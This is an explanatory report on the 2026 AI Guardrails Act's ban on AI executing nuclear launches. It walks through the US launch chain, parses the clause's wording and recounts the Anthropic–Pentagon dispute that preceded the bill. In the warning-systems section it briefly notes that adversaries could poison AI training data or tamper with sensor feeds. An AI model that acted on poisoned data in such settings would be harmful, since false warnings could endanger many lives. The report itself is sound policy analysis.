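# The AI Guardrails Act's Ban on Using AI to Launch Nuclear Weapons

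## How is a US nuclear launch ordered, and where could AI enter?

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the US Senate on 17 March 2026. The bill's nuclear clause, a single line, would prohibit the Department of Defense from using artificial intelligence (AI) "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." Execution comes late in the launch chain, the sequence that starts when a sensor picks up a possible attack and ends when a warhead explodes.

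The people and machines along that chain make up the nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3. It has about 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and radio links, which the military added piece by piece from the 1950s on. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard it has to meet as "always/never". A launch that the president orders must always go through, whatever damage the country has suffered, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These demands conflict because most safeguards against an unauthorized launch also slow an authorized one.

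### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. This authority rests mostly on policy tradition and the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's senior military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

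Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

In 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver described to a Senate committee two ways a launch can begin: the military wakes the president, or the president wakes the military. In the second case, there is no incoming missile to limit the time for a decision. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the officers taking the president's call would probably ask questions and bring in advisers before going further. Cold War planners built the system for the first case, a surprise attack, and the timings below apply to that case.

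### Detection and assessment

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the US coast might take half that. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to three places: STRATCOM in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organization in Colorado. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain have a range of about 3,000 miles and, according to Knight-Boyle, could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

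Officers want both kinds of sensor to agree, which the military calls "dual phenomenology." The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault or trick of the light that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. If their confidence is high enough, the president could hear of the attack within minutes of the launch, before any radar has confirmed it.

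Computers have been part of this work since the 1950s, when an air-defense network called SAGE linked warning radars to the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), today's missile-warning software is largely rule-based. Programmers set conditions in advance, such as a certain kind of heat source on a certain track. The program flags whatever meets them, and a human operator checks the result. The same input always produces the same output. A machine-learning algorithm instead extracts its own patterns from a large set of examples. This lets it handle signals too messy for anyone to write rules for, but engineers often cannot trace why it classified a given signal as it did. Nuclear planners have generally favored software whose logic they can inspect and verify.

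Machine learning is nevertheless used at the edge of the warning network. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems and operators took longer to assess a threat.

More ambitious uses are still proposals. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) envisages AI that would pool data from American and allied sensors, assign each sensor targets to track, and reduce false alarms. Clearer warning might even usefully slow the process by giving more officials time to confer. But Hays also points out that an enemy could poison the system's training data or tamper with the feeds that allies share, and the software would then spread errors faster. Certification is a bureaucratic obstacle as well. The military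 formally certifies its main warning satellites for nuclear use, which requires showing that they will do exactly what their designers intended, even under attack. Hays doubts that anyone has yet worked out how to give that assurance for a network of many cheaper satellites with AI merging their data.

### Briefing and decision

As evidence builds, officers hold a series of secure calls. In the first they weigh the warning data, in the next they deal with the missile attack itself, and in the last they oversee the sending of orders. Kehler said that more senior people join at each stage. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the duty officer at the Pentagon center would probably skip most of these steps and bring in the president immediately.

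The president could take the call in a bunker under the White House, on an aircraft or in a motorcade. The STRATCOM commander would likely set out the options, which come from the "black book", a set of prepared strike plans that travels with the president in a briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so planners cut them down to a short list.

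Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take all this in and choose, if the aim is to fire before the incoming warheads land. The president could instead wait out the attack, and submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate later. The president can also ask for a strike that isn't in the book of prepared options. STRATCOM planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with an expedited legal review, but they could not build a new plan involving hundreds of weapons in the middle of a crisis.

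Software that gathers, interprets or recommends while a person decides is called decision support, and this part of the launch process has the most room for it. Mishra and Reiner expect military AI in general to produce and compare several courses of action within seconds. In nuclear planning, that ability would loosen the limit on new options, and a president might then choose from options that a model had drafted minutes earlier. The president would still formally make the decision. How far people under that kind of pressure question a machine's output is a separate matter, which researchers study as automation bias.

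### From the order to the explosion

After choosing a strike plan, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon command center. The code does not unlock any weapon, though many people believe it does. The center then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted string reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that let crews authenticate the order, and codes that unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle says this step can take as little as one minute.

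The message goes out over several routes at once in case some have failed. Submarines can receive it without surfacing because very-low-frequency radio penetrates seawater, and Navy aircraft can transmit it through long trailing antennas. Within seconds of receiving the message, crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare the codes.

The two-person rule applies here. Two authorized operators must each confirm the order and act on it, and neither has enough information to complete the critical steps alone. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and they in effect vote on a launch. Each crew enters the strike plan's number into a launch computer and unlocks the missiles, and both officers turn their keys at the set time. Two crews' votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. The rule therefore protects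 strongly against a rogue officer or an accident but only weakly against a bad order that is properly authenticated.

Land-based missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order. A submarine needs around 15 minutes and, reportedly, four people to carry out the launch. Bombers are slower still, and commanders can call them back. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. Its guidance system steers it and the fuze detonates the warhead, both without human input. A land-based missile aimed at Russia would take about half an hour to arrive.

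This last stretch relies on encryption, radio links, targeting computers and the electronic locks, called permissive action links, that keep most US weapons from arming without the right code. How the modern locks work is secret. Hays sees some use for AI here too, in checking that a message is authentic or spotting a fault in a weapon's status, but warns that automating this stage could remove useful pauses or give an intruder a way into the software that controls arming. The Space Force is designing its next nuclear communications satellites with later AI features in mind.

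Speed is a poor reason to hand the final steps to a machine. The first land-based missile can launch about three minutes after the president's order, and AI could save very little of that time. Most of the half hour available goes to working out whether the attack is real and how to respond. Engineers also wouldn't need machine learning to replace the two people who turn the launch keys, because an ordinary switch wired to the incoming message could do it.

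### What the military plans to do with AI

General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, gave the fullest public statement of US intentions in Senate testimony in March 2025. Cotton said the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", asked for data scientists, and spoke of bridging the gap toward adopting the technology in "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton added that AI would stay subordinate to people, with a human in the loop for the actions critical to a presidential decision. Mishra and Reiner compare this with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly and referred only to new technologies for displaying and analyzing data. Admiral Richard Correll took over the command in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on STRATCOM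 (2026).

The United States is rebuilding NC3 itself at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. New warning satellites, communications satellites and airborne command posts are on order. Digital equipment is also replacing analog, which makes it easier to add AI but also easier for hackers to break in. The 2022 posture review listed "advanced decision support technology" among the possible improvements.

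Outsiders cannot easily establish what AI the system already contains. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, states that some NC3 components already use AI. Mishra and Reiner describe narrow tools for jobs such as monitoring, translation and predicting when equipment will fail. The rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check how a learning system would be certified or whether one has been.

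Government auditors have mostly written about cost and delay. The Congressional Research Service interprets the Government Accountability Office's June 2025 review of weapons programs as a sign of cost and schedule trouble in some NC3 systems. According to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026), the next year's review singled out Sentinel, the planned replacement for today's land-based missiles. The Air Force does not expect its new flying command post, the E-4C, to be operational until the mid to late 2030s, so a law limiting AI passed this decade could still influence how engineers design parts of the system.

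### How a bill becomes law, and the role of the NDAA

Slotkin's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. For its text to become law, the Senate and the House of Representatives would both have to pass it in identical form, and the president would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override a veto. Few defense bills become law on their own, because floor time is scarce and leaders rarely use it for a narrow bill when a larger one that could include it is coming.

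That vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes programs for a fiscal year, while separate appropriations acts supply the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members who want to change what the Pentagon does usually try to add the change to that bill. The armed services committee of each chamber drafts and amends its own version, which the full chamber can amend again on the floor. Negotiators then settle the differences between the two versions and drop many provisions in the process.

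Congress made much of the law on NC3 this way. The 2014 act created a council to oversee the system, and the 2024 act required a yearly assessment of its budget. The 2026 act withheld some Air Force funds until the service reported on its plans for a future airborne command post.

NDAA provisions vary in force. A statement of policy declares what the United States intends but forbids nothing. A prohibition, like the nuclear clause, makes an activity unlawful for the department, and a funding prohibition bars spending on it. Congress can also withhold money to press the department to act. For example, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed in its draft text for the 2027 act, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, to withhold a tenth of a service secretary's travel budget if an official could not certify that the service's satellite-navigation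 equipment was fully funded.

Slotkin also wanted her bill included in the same act. In the week before the Senate committee met to work on its version, she told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected the bill to be in the base text, the draft from which the committee starts. She said provisions get there when the two parties already agree on them.

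## What does the bill's nuclear clause prohibit?

In NBC News' *Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduces bill to draw red lines for AI use*, Slotkin described her bill as "a neat five pages" and said she had kept it short on purpose. The nuclear clause is ten words long. In the U.S. Senate's text, section 2(b) opens with "The Department of Defense is prohibited from using artificial intelligence as follows", and the first item on the list is "For the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The bill defines artificial intelligence but none of the other terms in the clause, so their meaning depends on ordinary English and on how officials and Congress have used the same words in other nuclear documents.

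### The wording

The word "execution" matters most. It normally means carrying out an existing order or plan, and the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters uses it that way. In its planning chapter, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, staff first choose targets, match weapons to them and work out which forces to send. The president then decides, and "force execution" follows. Congress used the word similarly in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, in a statement of policy (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) that endorsed the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

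Slotkin's clause mentions only "execution", so the natural reading is that it bars the Pentagon from using AI to carry out a launch but does not cover using AI to inform the decision, or even to make it. Officials who want to cover those earlier stages have usually added another verb. The Trump administration promised in a May 2026 report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote in an April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies about the risks of using AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" an action. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) also separates the authorization of a launch from its execution.

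The clause could also be read more broadly, as covering the whole process of launching a weapon, including the decision. "Execution of launching" is an odd phrase, since people execute orders and plans, and launching is already an act, so the drafters may have meant more than the act itself. But then they could have dropped "the execution of" and banned the use of AI to launch. Judges usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the only obvious effect of these words is to narrow the clause.

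The word "for" leaves open how large a part the AI has to play. The clause has no qualifier such as "autonomously" or "without human approval", unlike the bill's autonomous-weapons clause, which bans AI from using lethal force only where "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" are missing. Adding a person therefore would not make AI lawful under the nuclear clause, which makes the clause stricter at the execution stage than a requirement for a human in the loop. If AI software entered the launch commands and two officers approved each one, the Pentagon would still be using AI to execute a launch.

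The clause is also looser in one respect, because it does not require a human to be involved at all. It would not forbid a simple relay from firing a missile on receipt of a coded message, with nobody in the control center, unless the relay counted as AI. Slotkin said at the bill's introduction that it ensures "a human is on the switch", but the clause only rules out AI.

The word "using" also limits the ban. The Pentagon could pay a contractor to develop an AI launch system and test it against simulated orders without using it to launch anything. The drafters mention "formal development" and "fielding" elsewhere in the bill, so they could have listed those stages here. A system installed and switched on, ready to fire when an order came, is harder to classify. One could fairly argue that the Pentagon was already using it, much as a homeowner uses a burglar alarm on nights when nobody breaks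 in.

The drafters probably wrote "launching or detonating" because nuclear weapons reach their targets in different ways. A bomber crew drops a gravity bomb, which people would not normally call launching, but the bomb still detonates. A long-range missile is launched and detonates about half an hour later, and the clause has no verb for the flight in between. It also does not use "employment", the usual official term for using a nuclear weapon, which would have covered more of the process.

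### The definition of AI

The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Congress defined AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Under this definition, AI systems take in data from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference to formulate options for information or action."

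Congress wrote this definition to coordinate research, and the same chapter of the code sets up an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. President Biden reused the definition in a 2023 executive order on AI. An overly broad definition does little harm to a research program, but in a prohibition it may make it unlawful to use any system it covers for the banned purpose.

Taken alone, the opening sentence would cover a thermostat, because a person sets the temperature and the machine decides when to turn on the heat, which changes a real environment. The sentence about perceptions and models seems to exclude it, because a basic thermostat doesn't build a model. But the statute does not define "model". A missile's guidance computer measures acceleration, calculates the missile's position from equations of motion and selects a steering correction. An engineer would call those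 equations a model, while an AI researcher would more likely keep the word for something fitted to data.

The statute offers some support for the engineer's view. It separately describes machine learning as an application of AI in which systems learn from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed." This separate entry would have little purpose if only learning systems counted as AI, so some explicitly programmed software presumably counts too. That could include the rule-based programs the military already uses in missile warning.

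OMB avoided this problem in its memorandum. It excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", but added that no system is too simple to count as AI. The memorandum's definition therefore covers a small statistical model but not a huge rule-based program. OMB was interpreting a different definition, from the defense act for fiscal year 2019, so its exclusion does not apply to Slotkin's bill, and her drafters did not copy it into the text.

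### The launch chain, step by step

If the Pentagon put machine-learning software into every stage of its response to a missile attack, all of that software would meet the definition of AI. Whether the clause prohibited its use at each stage would therefore depend on the rest of the clause.

| Step | What the AI would do | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | Rate the likelihood that an attack is real | No |
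| Target selection | Choose which sites to strike | No |
| Strike options | Draft plans for the president | No, though the timing of a strike is a borderline case |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch, with people carrying out the order | Arguably, but the case is weak |
| Order transmission | Write, authenticate or route the launch order | Arguably, and the case is fairly strong |
| Crew action | Unlock and fire the missile | Clearly |
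| Missile guidance | Steer the missile or warhead in flight | Arguably, but the case is weak |
| Fuzing | Trigger the explosion | Clearly |

Warning assessment is the easiest step to place outside the clause. If the president believed a model's false warning of an attack and ordered a launch, AI would have contributed to a nuclear war. But the Pentagon would have used the AI to inform a decision, and people would have carried out the launch.

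Most target selection happens long before any crisis. STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how well each would withstand a nuclear explosion. Planners then choose aim points, sometimes placing one weapon to damage several targets. An AI model could do much of this work, and could get it wrong, without executing a launch. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which suggests that her office did not think a launch ban would be enough.

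Strike options come from what the handbook calls force planning, in which staff check which weapons are available, how long each would take to arrive and how to time the strikes. The handbook describes this as working out "the optimal execution of nuclear-capable forces", so a lawyer could argue that planning is part of execution. That argument is weak when the software drafts a plan months in advance. It would be much stronger if the software recalculated launch times after the president had given the order, because by then the Pentagon would be carrying out a decision.

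The main weakness in the wording is that it may not cover the decision to launch. If a model received the warning data, applied criteria that officials had approved in advance and issued a launch order that human crews obeyed, then on a literal reading the model would have made the decision and the crews would have executed it. A supporter of the clause could reasonably reply that issuing an order is the first step in carrying out a launch, but this blurs the line that other official texts draw between a decision and its execution. The clause would certainly apply if the model's output fired the missiles directly, without human crews.

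Current policy already rules out an AI ordering a nuclear launch, because only the president has that authority. The clause would not apply to a more realistic case, in which a president approves a model's recommendation within a few minutes. According to Liang, the version of the ban that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 refers to a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

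Sending the order is much closer to what the clause mainly prohibits. Military doctrine calls this stage force direction, which Shanahan defines as implementing decisions on the execution or termination of a strike. On almost any reading, software that composed the Emergency Action Message would be helping to execute a launch. It is less clear whether the clause covers authentication, because Congress listed "the validation of communications from command authorities" separately from the execution of presidential decisions in its 2025 statement of policy. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress regards the two as distinct.

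Two other uses at this stage are even harder to classify. Radio software that picks the least jammed frequency would handle a launch order like any other message, so it is debatable whether the Pentagon would be using it "for" a launch. A program that flags forged orders could only stop a launch, but every genuine order would also have to pass through it, so a strict reading of the clause might make this safety feature unlawful.

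An AI that replaced the officers in a missile control center would clearly be executing a launch. So would one that replaced the crew of the E-6B, a Navy aircraft from which the military can fire land-based missiles if the control centers are lost.

Neither verb clearly covers guidance. "Launching" might include the first few minutes of flight, while the rocket engines are burning, but the word is hard to apply to a warhead coasting through space. Software that switched a warhead to a different target in flight could therefore fall outside the nuclear clause, although it might break the bill's separate rule on autonomous weapons.

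Fuzing is clearly part of detonating a weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, each warhead's firing system has two independent safety switches, called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosion. Each switch opens only when it receives its own pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock. One pattern stands for human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon cannot store it. The weapon often stores the other pattern in a subsystem that senses the weapon's path. For a ballistic missile, that path goes up through the atmosphere, into space and back down. If the warhead senses the expected sequence, it detonates as designed without further human action.

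### Ordinary automation and the missing waiver

Today's fuzes are therefore automatic, and the broad definition of AI could cover them. The path-sensing subsystem perceives a real environment, compares it with what the designers specified and helps determine whether a nuclear explosion occurs. If that comparison counts as "model inference", the Pentagon already relies on AI to detonate its missile warheads, and the bill would outlaw those warheads.

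A court or a Pentagon lawyer would be very unlikely to accept this reading. Slotkin gave no hint that she wanted to ground the missile force, and matching a signal against a fixed pattern isn't what most people mean by a model. Launch-control computers, guidance systems and message routers are harder to classify. They all take in data and produce outputs that affect what happens next, and engineers will replace many of them during the current modernization. For each one, somebody in the department would have to decide whether its software was AI and whether its job was part of execution.

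An exclusion like OMB's would remove most of the doubt, but the clause would then plainly not cover a rule-based machine that launched missiles by itself in response to certain sensor readings. Such a machine could be just as dangerous as one that used machine learning. Congress could deal with both problems by requiring a human to carry out specified steps, whatever technology was involved.

The bill does not let the secretary of defense waive the nuclear clause, even to correct a mistake in it. Its waiver applies only to the clause on autonomous weapons, which the secretary can lift for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The secretary cannot delegate that decision, and must certify in writing that "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security require the waiver and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators, doing an equivalent job under equivalent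 conditions, to produce a result its commander did not intend. Congress must receive notice within five days.

The secretary cannot waive the ban for nuclear weapons. The secretary could not approve an AI launch system during a war, even if tests showed that it made fewer errors than missile crews, or exempt an old guidance computer that turned out to meet the definition of AI. Either would require a change in the law. If the military put a nuclear weapon on an autonomous aircraft, both the nuclear clause and the clause on autonomous weapons could apply, and waiving the second would leave the nuclear ban in place.

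Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares Slotkin's bill with several other Senate proposals and finds that hers relies almost entirely on its three prohibitions. Unlike the others, it includes no way of making sure that the people using AI systems understand them. This matters most during warning and planning, where the nuclear clause does not apply and officers would have to judge for themselves how far to trust the software.

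### How Slotkin's office described the bill

Senator Slotkin's office has claimed more for the bill than its text contains. The office's one-page explanation, *AI Guardrails Act*, argued that some military decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", and that only the president should decide on a nuclear launch, "not machines." The office's press release of 17 March 2026, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, went further, stating that the legislation "ensures" that the decision rests solely with the commander in chief.

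The bill does not mention the president or the commander in chief, and its nuclear clause does not contain the word "decision". Nothing in it gives anyone the power to order a launch. If the text had matched the summaries, Congress would have written the president's sole authority into statute, a major step that could have drawn the bill into the separate argument about whether one person should have this power. The clause avoids that argument by limiting the use of AI and leaving the chain of command unchanged.

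In the press release, the office also promised that the safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", from development and testing to monitoring after deployment. In the one-page summary, it wrote only that safeguards "should" govern those stages. In the bill, testing and monitoring are among the details that the secretary must send to Congress when waiving the rule on autonomous weapons. The nuclear clause does not require testing or monitoring, and it has no rule about development. The office seems to have described a general aim of the bill as if it applied to each of the three prohibitions.

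These statements support the argument that "execution" includes the decision. They show what Slotkin believed her bill would do, or at least what she wanted the public to believe. But judges begin with the words that Congress enacts, and many give little weight to what a sponsor told the press. A Pentagon lawyer advising on a new AI system would probably do the same.

### Only the Department of Defense

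The prohibitions apply only to the Department of Defense, but that covers most of what matters because the department has the missiles, bombers and submarines and the crews who operate them. The Department of Energy also has a large role because its National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the warheads and develops their safety technology. The bill would not stop that agency from designing an AI component for a warhead, but the military could not use the component to detonate the weapon. If the Energy Department resumed explosive nuclear testing, which the United States stopped in 1992, the clause would not restrict its use of AI to set off the device.

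The bill also does not cover the White House. An adviser there could ask a chatbot whether to recommend a nuclear strike without violating the clause, because the bill does not apply to the adviser and because asking for advice does not count as executing a strike. Whether Congress could bind the president directly is a separate constitutional question.

The bill also encourages the military to use more AI. The prohibitions follow a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion that takes its language from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It says the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to remain the leading military power, while ensuring that the Pentagon's use of AI is secure and reliable. The one-page summary calls for faster adoption in operations, planning, training and doctrine, with no exception for nuclear planning. An official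 who wanted AI to help assess missile warnings or draft strike options could therefore cite the bill as support.

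## Why was the bill introduced in March 2026?

Slotkin introduced her bill 18 days after talks broke down between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. The two sides discussed a hypothetical missile attack on the United States, but their dispute did not cover launching American nuclear weapons.

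### How the talks broke down

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In late 2024, it became the first major AI developer to agree to work on the military's classified networks. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to a Washington Post report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The government used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. In mid-February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) described Claude as the only AI model available in the military's classified systems.

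The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations and argued that the government should have the final say over how it used the technology. Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but would not give up its two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was too unreliable to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

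Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported for the news site Semafor that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role. A Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had raised any concern.

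Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. A senior official told Albergotti that if the company refused, Hegseth would force it to cooperate using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry. The official said Hegseth would also label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar the government from using its products even through other contractors. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to its own systems.

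The Pentagon sent Anthropic a final offer on the night of Wednesday, 25 February, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*, and Amodei turned it down on Thursday. On Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 4 March. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that the designation treats Anthropic as an adversary that might sabotage or tamper with national security systems.

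Also on 4 March, Michael wrote in an email that "we are very close here" to an agreement on wording. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that Anthropic later included the email in a court filing. If Michael was right, little disagreement over the contract remained, and other things probably contributed to the break. Anthropic had opposed the administration on state AI laws and on chip exports to China, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Post that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue."

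Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk, and was still challenging the designation in June, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). On 1 May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, Martin reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

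### Did nuclear weapons come up in the talks?

In Albergotti's account, Michael raised the possibility of a nuclear attack in early December, in a question to Amodei about missile defense. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them, because of the company's rule on autonomous weapons. The rule mattered because a defense against missiles that fast might have to fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot.

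Three days later, the Post published a similar account from a defense official, who said the conversation took place in January and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. People on the government's side told both outlets that Amodei had suggested the Pentagon contact Anthropic during the attack to work something out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract language had allowed missile defense. A person familiar with the matter gave a similar account in NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, and said the contract changes that would have allowed this use dated from December.

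The subject almost certainly came up. Michael later said on a podcast, SecurityWeek reported, that his debate with Anthropic included a scenario in which the United States had only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He also said the Pentagon needed AI for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. The date and the type of missile are less certain, and the sources may have been describing different conversations. The claim about Amodei's answer comes from unnamed people on one side, and Anthropic flatly denies it.

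Neither Albergotti nor the Post reported that the Pentagon had asked to use Claude to launch a nuclear weapon. A senior defense official told the Post that a human remained in the loop on all decisions about using nuclear weapons, and that there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI."

Slotkin's nuclear clause would not have settled the argument about missile defense either, because American interceptors do not carry nuclear warheads. An AI system that fired them would not be launching a nuclear weapon, even if the missile it destroyed carried one.

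### Slotkin's questions at the Senate hearing

On 26 February, the day Amodei rejected the final offer, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned two Pentagon nominees. Slotkin, a committee member who once worked in the Pentagon's policy office, raised the dispute with Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for assistant secretary for homeland defense (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nominations of*, 2026). Without naming Anthropic, she described its two conditions and said Hegseth had refused them.

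She then criticized both parties in Congress for giving the Pentagon "really no guidelines" and "really no law" on AI. She asked the committee to address the problem in that year's NDAA.

Slotkin asked Ditlevson about surveillance, since the job he wanted involved military activity inside the United States, and did not bring up nuclear weapons. He said that, to his knowledge, the office had no mass surveillance program. When she asked him to confirm that the department could not legally target Americans for their views, he said he was not "intimately familiar" with the exact language of the statutes and would defer to the department's lawyers. Slotkin told him to learn the law quickly.

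"Really no law" was an exaggeration, at least for surveillance. A few minutes later, Slotkin herself cited the National Security Act of 1947 and the reforms that followed Watergate. The claim was closer to the truth for weapons. The main rule on autonomous weapons was a Pentagon directive, which a future defense secretary could rewrite. Congress had passed a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons for 2025, but it did not prohibit anything.

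### Her reasons for acting in March

When Slotkin introduced the bill, she told NBC News that the Pentagon would spend the next year and many millions of dollars removing Anthropic's software from its classified systems "over a dispute that could have been handled if we just had law."

Her argument was reasonable, because a statute banning the uses that worried Anthropic would have automatically excluded them from a contract for "all lawful purposes." A statute is also harder to undo than the Pentagon's existing policies, which Anthropic feared a future administration could drop. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, in a statement quoted in San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. That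 objection would not apply to an act of Congress. The legal site Lawfare also argued that Congress should set the rules, and objected to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO."

But Slotkin's bill might not have satisfied Anthropic. It would let the defense secretary waive the rule on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would largely decide what level of human judgment was appropriate. A law also would not have removed the political hostility toward Anthropic. One person familiar with the military's work with AI companies told the Post that the administration and Republicans were looking for a way to get rid of the company "once and for all."

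The war with Iran made the subject more pressing, because the military was using AI to help choose targets while lawmakers debated limits on it. Legis1's *Senate Readiness Panel Grills Military Vice Chiefs on Joint Force Readiness* counts 4 March as the fifth day of fighting, which puts the start of the war at 28 February. NBC News reported that the military was still using Anthropic's technology to help identify targets in the war, despite the president's order.

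However, Slotkin did not base her published case for the bill on the war. Neither her office's press release nor its one-page summary mentions Iran, and the hearing took place two days before the fighting started. In the release, she said that Congress was "behind" in setting limits on AI and that the Pentagon was the first place to start, but also that the United States had to win the AI race against China. She complained to NBC News that an unhealthy political system was paying more attention to Greenland than to AI and lethal force.

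The legislative calendar probably explains the timing better. Slotkin told NBC News that she wanted to influence early conversations about the NDAA, and the Senate committee was due to work on its version in June. On 11 March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff of California, also a Democrat, was writing his own limits on military AI and saw the NDAA as one way to pass them.

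### Why she included nuclear weapons

Schiff's proposal, as Axios described it, covered autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the subjects of the Anthropic dispute. Slotkin added nuclear weapons and listed them first. Her office explained in a one-page summary that militaries must specify which decisions have to stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making." The office cited the weapons' potential for mass destruction as the reason to leave the launch decision to the president.

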